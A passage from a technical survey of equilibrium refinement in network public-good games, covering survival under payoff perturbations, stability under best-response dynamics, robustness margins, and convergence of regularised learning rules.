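Their criterion can select equilibria that do not survive the payoff perturbations. On the line of four, every equilibrium has the same total cost, but (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) give one inactive player 2 units of benefit, so they have the highest total payoff. Neither survives when δ rises to 1. Pandit and Kulkarni prove that, on a class of networks without cycles that includes this one, every equilibrium with the highest total payoff is specialised. The pair fits the definition of the class but is an exception, because every division gives the two players the same total payoff.

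A limit on sharing can also remove equilibria, although it is not a small change in payoffs. In *Netflix Games* (Gerke, Gutin and colleagues, 2019), each player who buys an account can share it with at most a fixed number of neighbours. Take a star with a centre and four outer players. If everyone can share with all their neighbours, then in equilibrium either the centre buys alone or all four outer players buy. If each account covers at most three neighbours, the equilibrium with one buyer disappears, because the outer player left out would buy an account and share it with the centre, who would then stop buying.

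Such sharing limits can also create equilibria. Gerke and colleagues join the centres of two stars, each with three outer players. If a buyer can share with at most three neighbours, there is an equilibrium in which both centres buy and each shares only with its own outer players. If the limit rises to four, a centre that buys also shares with the other centre, so neither needs to buy if the other does, and this equilibrium disappears.

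*Evolutionary network games* (Cimini 2017) studies the version in which each player either contributes or doesn't, and one contributor in the neighbourhood is enough. The analysis replaces each player's neighbours with the population average. If players imitate neighbours with higher payoffs, contributions die out unless everyone contributes at the start. This happens because a free-rider next to a contributor gets the same benefit without the cost, so contributors copy free-riders and never the reverse. The result isn't a Nash equilibrium, because any player would gain by contributing when nobody else does. If players choose best responses instead, play reaches equilibria with a definite share of contributors.

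Cimini describes two other ways to narrow the set of equilibria in this version. Boncinelli and Pin let players make rare mistakes and found that if contributors are the most prone to them, the equilibrium with the most contributors is selected in the long run. Galeotti and co-authors assumed that players know how many neighbours they have but not who those neighbours are or how many links each neighbour has. Players then cannot base their decisions on the details of the network, which greatly reduces the number of equilibria. This assumption may suit a large population better than a village, where farmers usually know who their neighbours talk to.

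Other models let players choose their links as well as their efforts. *Public Goods in Endogenous Networks* finds that differences in players' costs and in how much they value the good lead to different networks, and that in large societies a few players produce most of the good. Kinateder and Merlino (2022), in *Local Public Goods with Weighted Link Formation*, show that the predictions become sharper if players can also choose how strong each link is. The differences between players in these models do not vanish in a limit, so who contributes does not depend on an arbitrarily small cost advantage.

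## When the surviving equilibria are stable

Payoff perturbation tests whether an equilibrium survives small changes to the game's payoffs. Another test keeps the game fixed and examines what players do after being moved slightly away from the equilibrium. An equilibrium can pass either test and fail the other.

### Best-response dynamics

The second test requires a rule for how players adjust. In the continuous best-response dynamics, all players move toward their best responses at once, each at a speed equal to the distance still to go. In the public-good game this means

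dxᵢ/dt = max{1 − δsᵢ, 0} − xᵢ.

Play is at rest exactly at the Nash equilibria. An equilibrium, or a closed set of equilibria, is asymptotically stable if play that starts close enough to it stays close and converges to it. When play converges to a set, different starting points may lead to different members.

For the pair at δ = 1, the whole segment of equilibria is asymptotically stable, although no single equilibrium on it is. Each has other equilibria arbitrarily close to it, and play that starts at one of those stays there. If the players start at (0.7, 0.2), their total effort is 0.1 too low, and both efforts rise at the same rate until play reaches the segment at (0.75, 0.25). If player 1 adjusted three times as fast as player 2, play would instead reach the segment at (0.775, 0.225).

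The potential P rises along every path until every player is at a best response. Its rate of change is the sum over players of (1 − xᵢ − δsᵢ)·dxᵢ/dt. If δsᵢ is at most 1, player i's term is (dxᵢ/dt)². If δsᵢ is above 1, player i reduces effort at the rate xᵢ, so the term is xᵢ(xᵢ + δsᵢ − 1), which is at least xᵢ². Every term is therefore at least (dxᵢ/dt)², which is positive unless player i is already at a best response.

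Bramoullé and colleagues show that a single equilibrium is therefore asymptotically stable exactly when it is a strict local maximum of P. Bervoets and Faure prove that a component is asymptotically stable exactly when each of its points is a local maximum of P. The same components are stable under any smooth enough adjustment process that rests at the equilibria, raises P everywhere else and keeps efforts within bounds, so the results hold even when players adjust at different speeds.

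### Stable equilibria on networks

Bramoullé and Kranton gave the first stability result in 2007, for δ = 1 and a process in which all players switch to their best responses in each round. An equilibrium is stable under this process exactly when it is specialised and every inactive player has at least two contributing neighbours. The contributors then form a maximal independent set "of order at least two".

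Two contributing neighbours are enough because play returns to the equilibrium after a small change in everyone's effort. Each inactive player still receives nearly 2 units and so returns to zero in the next round. In the round after that, the contributors receive nothing and return to 1. If an inactive player had only one contributing neighbour, the player would make up for a small cut in that neighbour's effort, and the neighbour would then have no reason to reverse the cut.

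This condition also guarantees that an equilibrium survives small changes in δ and costs. It holds for (1, 0, 1) on the line of three and for both specialised equilibria of the ring of four. No equilibrium of the pair, the kite or the line of four meets it.

For other values of δ, Bramoullé and colleagues used the continuous dynamics. Take an equilibrium whose inactive players are all strictly inactive, and displace the active players' efforts by a small vector e. The inactive players stay at zero, and the displacement changes according to

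de/dt = −(I + δG_A)e,

where G_A is the network among the active players. A displacement along an eigenvector of G_A with eigenvalue λ shrinks at the rate 1 + δλ, or grows if that number is negative. The lowest eigenvalue gives the most dangerous direction, so the equilibrium is asymptotically stable if and only if

|λ_min(G_A)| < 1/δ.

If |λ_min(G)| < 1/δ, then P is strictly concave and the game has only one equilibrium, which is stable. If |λ_min(G)| > 1/δ, every stable equilibrium has at least one inactive player. The set of active players in a stable equilibrium then cannot have a proper subset that is the active set of another equilibrium.

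Two six-player networks illustrate what the eigenvalue measures. Every player in both networks has three neighbours, so both have an equilibrium in which everyone contributes 1/(1 + 3δ). In the first, the players form two groups of three, and each player is linked to everyone in the other group but to no one in their own. If one player raises their effort, all three neighbours cut back, and none of them is affected by the others' cuts. The lowest eigenvalue is −3, and the equal-effort equilibrium is stable only for δ below 1/3. The second network is a prism, with two triangles joined by three links. Two of each player's neighbours are linked to each other, so when one of them cuts back, the other has less reason to. The lowest eigenvalue is −2, and the equal-effort equilibrium is stable up to δ = 1/2.

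In general, |λ_min| is large when the players can be split into two groups with many links between them and few within them. For any such split of n players, |λ_min| is at least 2/n times the amount by which links between the groups outnumber links within them. Bramoullé and colleagues apply this to research by firms. When links are mostly local, all firms in a cluster may do some research in a stable equilibrium, but with more links to distant firms, only a few firms do research in the stable equilibria.

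Stability above the eigenvalue bound depends on effort having a lower limit of zero. In *Games Played on Networks*, Bramoullé and Kranton note that if actions could take any value, the game would almost always have a single equilibrium, which would be unstable whenever network effects were strong. The lower limit helps because strictly inactive players do not respond to small changes, which breaks the chain of reactions.

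When some players are weakly inactive, the eigenvalue condition on the active group does not guarantee stability, because weakly inactive players also respond to small changes in others' contributions. At (0, 1, 0) on the line of three with δ = 1, the active group is a single player, so its network has eigenvalue 0 and the condition holds. The equilibrium is still unstable, because the end players start contributing as soon as the middle player cuts back.

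### Stable components at δ = 1

Bervoets and Faure found a test for δ = 1 that covers weakly inactive players and continua of equilibria. A component is asymptotically stable exactly when it contains at least one specialised equilibrium and every specialised equilibrium in it is a local maximum of P. We therefore need to check only these finitely many points, however complicated the component is.

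Each check uses only the network. An inactive player is a dependant of contributor i if i is the player's only contributing neighbour. A specialised equilibrium is a local maximum of P exactly when each contributor's dependants are all linked to one another. If contributor i has two unlinked dependants, j and k, then P rises by ε² when i cuts effort by 2ε and j and k each contribute ε, and the dynamics lead away from the equilibrium.

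On the line of three, (0, 1, 0) fails because the end players are dependants of the middle player but have no link to each other. On the kite, (0, 1, 0, 0) fails similarly because player 1 has no link to players 3 or 4. The kite's continuum, (1, 0, β, 1 − β), passes because at each end player 1 has no dependants and the other contributor has exactly one. The two joined segments on the line of four also pass.

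Total effort alone does not determine whether a continuum of equilibria is stable. Bervoets and Faure give an eight-player network with two continua, each with a total effort of 3. One is stable, but play can leave the other from one of its two specialised equilibria, because a contributor there has two unlinked dependants.

Every network has at least one stable component. One such component contains the equilibrium corresponding to a largest independent set. If a member of this set had two unlinked dependants, replacing that member with them would give a larger independent set, which is impossible. The equilibrium therefore has the highest possible P, as does every other equilibrium in its component. Bervoets and Faure counted stable components and found that 83 percent of connected four-player networks have exactly one, compared with 68 percent of ten-player networks, a few of which have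 six. The prediction from best-response dynamics therefore often depends on where play starts.

Stability also depends on the size of the players' steps. If both members of the pair jump to their best responses at once, they alternate forever between (0.7, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.3). With any smaller fixed step toward the best response, the pair converges. In a triangle, the players converge only if they close less than two thirds of the distance to their best responses in each round. The stable components are the same as in continuous time if players revise one at a time in random order, or if their steps shrink slowly enough toward zero.

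### Survival without stability

The equal-effort equilibrium of the ring of four survives every small change in δ and costs, but it is unstable. The ring's lowest eigenvalue is −2, so the stability condition fails at δ = 1. Suppose players 1 and 3 raise their efforts from 1/3 to 1/3 + ε while players 2 and 4 lower theirs to 1/3 − ε. Players 1 and 3 now receive 2ε less, so they want to contribute 1/3 + 2ε, while players 2 and 4 want to contribute 1/3 − 2ε. The displacement doubles about every 0.7 units of time at first, and play ends at (1, 0, 1, 0).

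The linear equations that guarantee this equilibrium survives locate the point where every player plays a best response, but they do not determine whether players with strategies near that point move toward it or away from it.

Stability can also disappear in the limit. On the line of three, (0, 1, 0) is asymptotically stable for every δ above 1, when the end players are strictly inactive, but unstable at δ = 1. This happens because the third equilibrium is nearby when δ is just above 1. In that equilibrium, each end player contributes (δ − 1)/(2δ² − 1) and the middle player contributes (2δ − 1)/(2δ² − 1). Play that starts there stays there, so play cannot return to (0, 1, 0) from every point at that distance. The distance is about 0.18 at δ = 1.1 and 0.024 at δ = 1.01, and it tends to zero as δ falls to 1. Checking stability only in the perturbed games with δ above 1 would miss the instability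 at δ = 1.

A stable limit can also come from unstable equilibria. For δ slightly above 1, the pair's equal-effort equilibrium is unstable because any difference between the players' efforts grows at the rate δ − 1. As δ falls to 1, this equilibrium converges to (½, ½), which belongs to a stable segment.

*Perturbations of Set-Valued Dynamical Systems, with Applications to Game Theory* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin, 2012) gives an example with a single equilibrium. Members of a population choose among four actions arranged in a circle. Each action earns 2 against the one before it, −1 against the one opposite and 0 otherwise. Under best-response dynamics, play reaches the equal mixture of the four actions from every starting point. If players follow the logit rule instead, the equal mixture is still the only equilibrium, but it is unstable whenever the noise is small. Play then appears to circle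 it, more tightly as the noise decreases.

### Conditions that connect survival and stability

If the perturbed games also have potentials, three conditions link the two tests. Let Pₙ be the potential of the nth perturbed network game, and suppose that eₙ, the largest difference between Pₙ and P, tends to zero. This holds when the analyst changes the common δ, the unit costs or the link strengths, provided each link stays equally strong in both directions. We again cap efforts at 2, which rules out no equilibrium of these games.

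The first condition is that the equilibria along the sequence are global maximisers of the perturbed potentials. Suppose these equilibria converge to x. Then x maximises P, by the closed-graph argument applied to the potentials instead of the payoffs, and is therefore an equilibrium of the original game. P is constant on the component containing x, so every point of this component maximises P, and the component is asymptotically stable.

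Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean prove that limits of maximisers are maximisers even for discontinuous potentials, as long as they are upper semicontinuous. Since every sequence of maximisers has a convergent subsequence, at least one equilibrium in a stable component survives along a subsequence. A local maximum of Pₙ is not enough, because (0, 1, 0) on the line of three is a strict local maximum for every δ above 1.

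An equilibrium that maximises the potential may not survive small mistakes. In an example by Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean, player 1 chooses T or B and player 2 chooses L, C or R. Both players get 1 at (T, L), (T, C), (B, L) and (B, R), and 0 otherwise. All four profiles maximise the potential, but L weakly dominates C and R, so player 2 chooses L in every perfect equilibrium. They also prove that the maximisers always include a stable set in Kohlberg and Mertens's sense. In most games with an upper semicontinuous potential, every maximiser is also essential relative to such games.

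Under the second condition, stability implies survival. Suppose a component of the original game is asymptotically stable, and let v be the value of P on it. Then P is less than v at all other profiles near the component.

1. Choose a small closed region around the component. On its boundary, P is at most v − g for some g > 0.
2. Once eₙ is below g/2, Pₙ is above v − g/2 on the component and below v − g/2 on the boundary. The highest point of Pₙ in the region therefore lies away from the boundary.
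3. No player can raise Pₙ by a small change from this point. Because Pₙ is concave in each player's own effort, a large change cannot raise it either, so the point is an equilibrium of the perturbed game.

When the perturbed games keep a potential, a stable component therefore always has a perturbed equilibrium near it. The perturbed equilibria that maximise Pₙ in the region form one or more stable components, but others nearby may be unstable. For example, on the pair with δ slightly above 1, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are stable but equal effort is not.

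The third condition transfers stability from the perturbed games to the limit. Suppose equilibria xⁿ converge to x and, for some fixed distance r, play starting within r of xⁿ converges to xⁿ in every perturbed game. Since Pₙ rises along these paths, Pₙ(y) ≤ Pₙ(xⁿ) for every y within r of xⁿ. In the limit, P(y) ≤ P(x) for every y less than r away from x, so x is a local maximum of P. If x is isolated, it is asymptotically stable. The line's (0, 1, 0) fails this condition when δ > 1, because no fixed r works for the whole sequence.

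If x belongs to a continuum of equilibria, the argument requires the region of attraction to contain a fixed neighbourhood of the whole component. When it does, every point of the component is a local maximum of P, so the component is stable. The pair meets this condition as δ rises to 1, because each perturbed game has a single equilibrium that attracts play from every starting point.

### The shape of a component

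Without a potential, the index provides a weaker connection. Demichelis and Ritzberger, in *From evolutionary to strategic stability* (2003), show that a component can be asymptotically stable under any of a broad class of adjustment processes only if its index equals its Euler characteristic. The Euler characteristic is a number that depends on a set's shape, and it is 1 for a point or a segment and 0 for a closed loop. If a component is stable in this way and its Euler characteristic is not zero, it also contains a stable set in Kohlberg and Mertens's sense.

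An isolated equilibrium must therefore have index +1 to be stable. The equal-effort equilibrium of the ring of four has index −1, and (0, 1, 0) on the line of three has index 0, so neither is stable. The pair's segment has index +1, as stability requires. Benaïm and colleagues state a version of the result for general dynamical systems, and this version also covers games with a continuum of actions.

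The ring of five players at δ = 1 shows the limits of this test. Its equal-effort equilibrium has index +1, because I + G has two negative eigenvalues and so a positive determinant, but it is unstable because the lowest eigenvalue of G is about −1.62. All other equilibria have the form (1, 0, β, 1 − β, 0) or are rotations of this profile, and together they form a closed loop of five segments. The loop is stable by Bervoets and Faure's test, because no contributor in a specialised equilibrium has more than one dependant. Its index is 0, which follows from its shape.

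A stable loop of equilibria may have no equilibrium near it after a payoff change. Benaïm and colleagues prove that after any small change to the dynamics, there is still an asymptotically stable set near the original one, but this set may contain no equilibrium. In one of their examples, three drivers choose between two roads. Each gets −1 if all three choose the same road and 0 otherwise. The profiles in which each road is certain to have at least one driver form a stable loop of equilibria with index 0.

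If the drivers are arranged in a circle and each gets a small bonus whenever the previous driver travels alone, no equilibrium remains near the loop. When driver 1 is alone, driver 3 gains by switching roads, which leaves driver 2 alone. Driver 1 then gains by switching, which leaves driver 3 alone, and so on. Play that starts near the loop stays near it and keeps moving. The second condition above does not apply because the perturbed game, unlike the original, has no potential. The drivers' common payoff is a potential for the original game, but a potential for the perturbed game would have to rise at every step of an endless cycle.

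### How long convergence takes

Asymptotic stability guarantees that play returns to equilibrium but not that it does so in a reasonable time. Misiak and Dziubiński (2026), in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, study a process in which one randomly chosen player at a time moves to a best response. Near a stable equilibrium with active group A and only strictly inactive players outside it, the remaining distance shrinks over one round of n revisions by a factor of about

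exp(−(1 + δλ_min(G_A))).

The exponent approaches zero as δ approaches the stability bound, so convergence can be arbitrarily slow. On the pair with δ = 0.99, halving the difference between the players' efforts takes about 69 rounds. In the continuous dynamics, this difference shrinks at the rate 1 − δ and also takes about 69 units of time to halve, while an error in total effort shrinks at the rate 1 + δ and halves in about 0.35 units.

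This seriously weakens (½, ½) as a prediction about two farmers whose trials are almost perfect substitutes. As δ rises toward 1, the equilibrium gets closer to equal division, but the players take longer and longer to reach it. For a long time they would stay near whatever division they started from, as they would at δ = 1.

Eigenvalues do not determine the speed of convergence far from equilibrium. Misiak and Dziubiński compare a star with four outer players to a ring of four with a fifth player who has no links. The two networks have the same eigenvalues, the lowest being −2. In simulations with δ near ½, convergence is very slow on the ring but not on the star. At that δ, the star's centre is already inactive, and the outer players have no links to one another.

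A late change in who contributes can also cause delay. Play may nearly settle in one part of a network before an inactive player next to it starts contributing, which upsets the earlier adjustment and can set off further changes. When substitution is strong (δ above about 0.62), the active players in every stable equilibrium form separate groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else.

### Links that do not run both ways

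All the results based on P require links that are symmetric, at least after rescaling. Bayer and colleagues show that play may cycle without such links. Suppose δ = 1 and there are three players, where player 1 benefits only from player 2, player 2 only from player 3, and player 3 only from player 1. If play starts at (1, 0, 0) and players 2, 1 and 3 revise repeatedly in that order, it goes through (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1) before returning to (1, 0, 0). This process never reaches the only equilibrium, ½ each, although the continuous dynamics do.

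This circle also has no specialised equilibrium. *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (2025) proves that with one-way links, the sets of contributors in specialised equilibria are exactly the kernels of the network. A kernel is a set of players with no links among themselves such that every outsider benefits from at least one member. In the circle of three, any two players are linked, so a kernel could have only one member, and that member would benefit only one of the two outsiders. The guarantee that every network has a specialised equilibrium therefore depends on links running both ways.

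Even slightly unequal links can prevent continuous adjustment from settling. This happens in the ring of five when each player values the next player's effort at 1 + h and the previous player's at 1 − h, with h small and positive. Near (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), player 4 receives slightly less than 1 unit from player 3 and starts to contribute. Player 3 counts player 4's effort at more than its full value and cuts back, until player 4 has taken over. Player 2 then takes over from player 1 in the same way, and the contributions keep moving around the ring. The only remaining equilibrium is the equal-effort one, which is still unstable. When h is zero, the equilibria along this path form a stable loop, which survives every small change that keeps links reciprocal.

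Bayer and colleagues identify two classes of networks in which players who revise one at a time converge, under mild conditions on the order of revisions. In the first, rescaling the players' efforts makes all links symmetric. This requires each link to matter to both players in the same direction, and the ranking of importance to be consistent. For example, if the links between players 1 and 2 and between players 2 and 3 each matter equally to both players, then any link between 1 and 3 must too. The ring with weights 1 + h and 1 − h violates the consistency requirement, because the next neighbour matters more to every player than the previous one.

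In the second class, after rescaling, each player's own effort affects them more than all the other players combined. These games have a single equilibrium. The class includes every network of one-way links without a directed cycle, such as cities along a river that are affected only by the cities upstream. The first city settles on its stand-alone effort whatever the others do, the second then responds to that fixed effort, and each city further down can settle once those above it have.

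## Equilibria that stay exactly in place under small payoff changes

An essential equilibrium may move slightly when payoffs change slightly. A stricter requirement is that the same profile remains an equilibrium of every game close enough to the original. An equilibrium that meets this requirement needs no adjustment if the model's payoffs are slightly wrong.

### The margin of robustness

In finite games we can measure how far an equilibrium is from failing. Arditti, Como and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Nash Equilibria in Network Games*, define the margin of robustness of a pure equilibrium as the size of the smallest payoff change that stops it from being an equilibrium. Let gᵢ be the least that player i can lose by deviating alone. The margin is then

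μ = ½ · min gᵢ,

where the minimum is over all players. We saw earlier that smaller changes leave a strict equilibrium in place. A slightly larger change breaks it if it lowers the equilibrium payoff of the player with the smallest gᵢ and raises that player's payoff from the best deviation by the same amount.

In the drivers' game, a driver who alone deviates from "both left" gets −10 instead of 1, so the margin is half the difference, or 5.5. In Nash's example, the margin is ½ for (a, a) and 0 for (b, b).

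The margin is positive exactly when the equilibrium is strict. No mixed equilibrium meets the requirement, because a tiny bonus for one of the actions a player mixes between breaks the tie. Sun and Guo (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games*, where payoffs are fixed but the analyst may slightly misjudge what share of a population uses each action. If payoffs are linear in these shares, then apart from exceptional cases with ties, only strict pure equilibria remain best responses at all nearby shares.

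### Coordination and anti-coordination on a network

Suppose each player on a network chooses +1 or −1, gains 1 for each neighbour who makes the same choice and loses 1 for each who makes the other. A player with p matching neighbours and q differing neighbours gets p − q. Switching reverses the sign of this payoff, which lowers it by 2(p − q). The margin of an equilibrium is therefore the smallest p − q of any player.

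Six players form two triangles joined by a single link. If everyone makes the same choice, the players with the fewest neighbours have two, so the margin is 2. In another equilibrium, one triangle chooses +1 and the other −1. Each of the two players who link the triangles then has two matching neighbours and one differing neighbour, so the margin is 1.

Arditti and colleagues prove that on every network, the profiles in which everyone agrees have the largest margin. These profiles also maximise the game's exact potential, which is the number of links between players who match minus the number between players who differ. In the example, the potential is 7 when everyone agrees and 5 when the triangles disagree.

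The most robust equilibrium need not maximise the potential if players want to differ from their neighbours rather than match them. Arditti and colleagues show this with two equilibria, A and B, on a network of seven players. The table gives each player's payoff, which is now the number of neighbours who choose a different action minus the number who choose the same one.

| Player | Neighbours | Choice in A | Payoff in A | Choice in B | Payoff in B |
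|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6 | −1 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 4, 6 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 | +1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 6 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2, 3, 5 | +1 | 3 | +1 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | −1 | 1 | +1 | 1 |

The potential, half the sum of the payoffs, is 6 in A and 4 in B. The margin, the lowest single payoff, is 0 in A and 1 in B. A has the highest potential this network allows, but player 1 is indifferent in it, so an arbitrarily small bonus for switching breaks the equilibrium.

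Arditti and colleagues contrast this with the theorem that a unique potential maximiser is robust to incomplete information. Ui (1998), in *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games*, proved this for games in which payoffs are as modelled with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise some players have a strictly dominant action. In these games, the strategies that maximise the expected potential, given that players with a dominant action use it, form an equilibrium.

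1. If all the other players played their part of the maximiser, the expected potential would be at least (1 − ε)G₁ + εG₀. The chosen strategies do at least as well.
2. If they lead to the maximiser with probability π, their expected potential is at most πG₁ + (1 − π)G₂.
3. Combining the two gives π ≥ 1 − ε(G₁ − G₀)/(G₁ − G₂).

Player 1 can switch at A without changing the potential, so A is not the only maximiser and Ui's theorem does not apply to it. We can make A the only maximiser by adding 0.1 to the payoffs of players 1 and 4 for choosing +1 and subtracting 0.1 for choosing −1. The theorem then applies, but A's margin is only 0.1, compared with 0.9 for B.

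The two results conflict less than this suggests. The potential of A is now 6.2, the second highest value is 6 and the lowest is −10.2, so Ui's bound is 1 − 82ε, which guarantees nothing once ε exceeds about 0.012. In general, deviating from a unique maximiser lowers the player's payoff by at least G₁ − G₂, so the margin is at least half that difference. If the margin is small, the maximiser's potential is therefore only slightly above the second highest value, and Ui's guarantee is weak. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2023), in *Strict robustness to incomplete information*, combine the two kinds of error by requiring only that payoffs be close to the modelled ones with high probability. They prove robustness for a generalised kind of strict potential maximiser, mainly in games where higher actions by some players make higher actions more attractive to others.

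Arditti and colleagues also use the margin to find equilibria on networks where some players want to match their neighbours and others want to differ. Such a game may have no pure equilibrium. With one player of each kind, for example, one of them always wants to switch. But a pure equilibrium exists if every player who wants to match has at least as many neighbours who want to match as neighbours who want to differ. When all the players who want to match make the same choice, none of them gains by switching, whatever the others do. With that choice fixed, the game among the others has a potential and therefore a pure equilibrium.

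### A small but steep change in payoffs

If players choose from a continuum of actions, no equilibrium stays in place under every small payoff change. *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves this for games with smooth payoffs and closed, bounded, convex action sets. The paper studies local equilibria, in which no player gains from a small deviation. In games where each payoff is concave in the player's own action, such as the public-good game, these are the same as Nash equilibria.

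Suppose a single player picks x from 0 to 1 and receives x, so the best choice is 1. Now subtract

ε·exp(2(x − 1)/ε)

from the payoff. This term never exceeds ε, but at x = 1 its slope is 2, however small ε is. The slope of the payoff there changes from 1 to −1, so the player does better by choosing slightly less than 1. For ε = 0.01 the best choice is about 0.9965, and moving there gains only 0.0015.

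A term of this kind breaks any equilibrium at which some player's small move would cause a loss proportional to its size. If no small move would cause such a loss, adding a small linear term is enough to make one profitable. Neither problem affects a strict equilibrium of a finite game. Expected payoffs in a finite game are linear in the probabilities, so a small change to the payoff table changes their slopes only slightly.

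Lotidis and colleagues therefore compare payoff gradients instead of payoffs. Player i's gradient vᵢ(x) is the derivative of i's payoff with respect to i's own action. Writing v(x) for the list of all players' gradients, the distance between two games is

sup over profiles x of ‖v(x) − ṽ(x)‖,

where ṽ belongs to the perturbed game. The steep term above now produces a distance of 2 for every ε, so it no longer counts as a small change. By contrast, paying a player an amount that depends only on other players' actions may change payoffs greatly, but the distance is zero because no incentive changes.

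### Which equilibria pass the gradient test

An equilibrium x* is strategically robust if it remains an equilibrium of every game within some positive distance of the original. Call z a feasible direction if the players can move from x* in that direction without leaving their action sets, or if z is a limit of such directions. Lotidis and colleagues prove that x* is robust exactly when there is an m > 0 such that

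v(x*)·z ≤ −m‖z‖ for every feasible direction z.

The left-hand side is the move's first-order effect on payoffs, with each player's part evaluated separately. Every small move away from a robust equilibrium therefore causes a loss roughly proportional to its size.

If the gradients change by less than m, the effect of any feasible move stays negative, so x* is still an equilibrium. Conversely, if some feasible direction has an effect of zero, an arbitrarily small linear term can make that effect positive for one of the players.

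This condition can hold only at an extreme point of the set of profiles, meaning a point that does not lie between two others. At any other point, the players can move both forwards and backwards along some direction, and the effect cannot be negative both ways. A robust equilibrium must also be at a sharp corner. Every point on the edge of a disc is extreme, for example, but a player there can move almost along the edge in either direction, and the best choice shifts slightly whenever the gradient turns.

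If each player chooses one number from an interval, the condition is that every player is at an end of the interval and strictly prefers to go beyond it. The largest possible m is then the smallest slope, in absolute value, that any player faces. Lotidis and colleagues name several classes of games in which almost every game has a robust equilibrium, including some models of traffic routing and markets where firms have little or no influence on prices.

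### Applying the test to the line of three

The equilibrium (1, 0, 1) on the line of three survives every small change in the substitution rate and in costs, but it fails this test. With δ = 1, b(y) = 2 ln(1 + y) and c = 1, player i's gradient is 2/(1 + xᵢ + sᵢ) − 1. The middle player receives 2 units and has a gradient of −1/3, which meets the condition, but each end player has a gradient of 2/2 − 1 = 0, so a small change in their effort has no first-order effect on their payoff.

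Lowering player 1's unit cost by 0.01 changes the gradients by only 0.01, but player 1 then wants to contribute about 1.02, so the equilibrium moves from (1, 0, 1) to about (1.02, 0, 1). An essential equilibrium, which *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games* (2026) calls payoff-robust, may move in this way.

Every equilibrium of the public-good game fails the stricter test, whatever the network, because at least one player is always active and an active player chooses the effort at which the gradient is zero.

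The result changes if the players cannot reach that effort. Suppose nobody can contribute more than 0.9. In the equilibrium (0.9, 0, 0.9), the end players have a gradient of about 0.05 and would like to contribute more, while the middle player still strictly prefers to contribute nothing. This equilibrium is robust, and small changes in costs leave it exactly in place. Such limits can be realistic, since a farmer has limited land for seed trials.

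The result also changes if players can choose only whether to contribute. Arditti and colleagues consider a version in which a contribution costs c, between 0 and 1, and each player gets 1 if they or a neighbour contribute. A player who contributes would lose 1 − c by stopping, and one who free-rides would lose c by contributing. Every pure equilibrium therefore has the same margin, half the smaller of c and 1 − c. On the line, both (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) stay in place, although only the first is essential when effort can vary continuously. An equilibrium may therefore pass the strict test because the model describes the players' choices coarsely.

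### Learning from noisy gradients

Robust equilibria have a further property that concerns how players learn. In the best-response dynamics, players know their best responses. In "follow the regularised leader", a family of rules common in machine learning, each player needs only a noisy estimate of their own gradient. Player i keeps a running score yᵢ and repeats two steps:

1. Choose the action xᵢ that maximises yᵢ·xᵢ − hᵢ(xᵢ).
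2. Add γ times the estimated gradient to yᵢ, where γ > 0 is the step size.

The function hᵢ, called the regulariser, is strongly convex and stops the player from jumping to an extreme action on little evidence. *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions* (2016) describes two standard choices. With hᵢ(xᵢ) = ½‖xᵢ‖², the player chooses the feasible action closest to the score. With an entropic regulariser, Σp log p, where p ranges over the probabilities of the player's actions, the player follows the logit rule with scores in place of expected payoffs.

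If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the noise averages out. The same 2016 paper proves that, under mild conditions, play then converges to the set of equilibria in any game with a concave exact potential. The pair at δ = 1 has such a potential, b(x₁ + x₂) − c(x₁ + x₂), so play converges to the segment of equilibria.

Lotidis and colleagues keep the step size constant, as is common in practice, so each new error has as much influence as the first. They show that play then has zero probability of converging to an equilibrium in the interior of the action sets. The actions could settle there only if the relevant scores settled too, but the noise keeps moving the scores.

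A robust equilibrium, by contrast, attracts play with any regulariser. If play starts close enough and the step size is small enough, it converges to the equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired. Near the equilibrium, the gradients push the scores in a consistent direction. The total push grows in proportion to the number of rounds t, while the accumulated noise typically grows only like √t, so the scores move further and further past the point at which the player chooses the corner.

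A variant of an example by Lotidis and colleagues shows why the running score matters. A player again picks x from 0 to 1 and receives x, but estimates the slope as 3 or −1 with equal probability. With the quadratic regulariser, the score rises by γ per round on average, and once it is far above 1, an estimate of −1 does not change the choice. If the player instead applies each estimate directly to the current action, the surplus above 1 is lost, and the choice never settles because from x = 1 the player moves down to 1 − γ half the time.

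The convergence result also holds if players observe only their payoffs and estimate gradients by trying small random changes, provided that these changes shrink at a suitable rate. For finite games, *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) had already shown that an equilibrium is stable and attracting under these rules exactly when it is strict. Many games have no strict equilibrium, so *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) extends the result to sets. Given a subset of each player's pure actions, the set of all mixtures of these actions attracts play exactly when any player who unilaterally deviates from the set is worse off.

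### When robustness fails

At a corner where the gradient is zero, convergence can depend on the regulariser. In an example by Lotidis and colleagues, one player picks x from 0 to 1 and receives −¾x^(4/3). The best choice is 0, but the slope, −x^(1/3), is zero there. The gradient estimates contain standard normal noise. If z is the score with its sign reversed, x approaches 0 only if z grows without bound.

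- With h(x) = x log x, the player chooses x = e^(−z−1) when z is large. The slope that pushes z upward then shrinks exponentially in z. This is too weak to outweigh the noise, so z keeps returning to low values, and the probability of convergence is 0.
- With h(x) = −2√x, the player chooses x = 1/z², and the push shrinks only like z^(−2/3). A push that shrinks more slowly than 1/z is enough to drive z to infinity, so the probability of convergence is 1.

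The example proves that, without robustness, the convergence theorem would fail for at least one regulariser. The second case shows that a particular rule can still converge to a non-robust corner.

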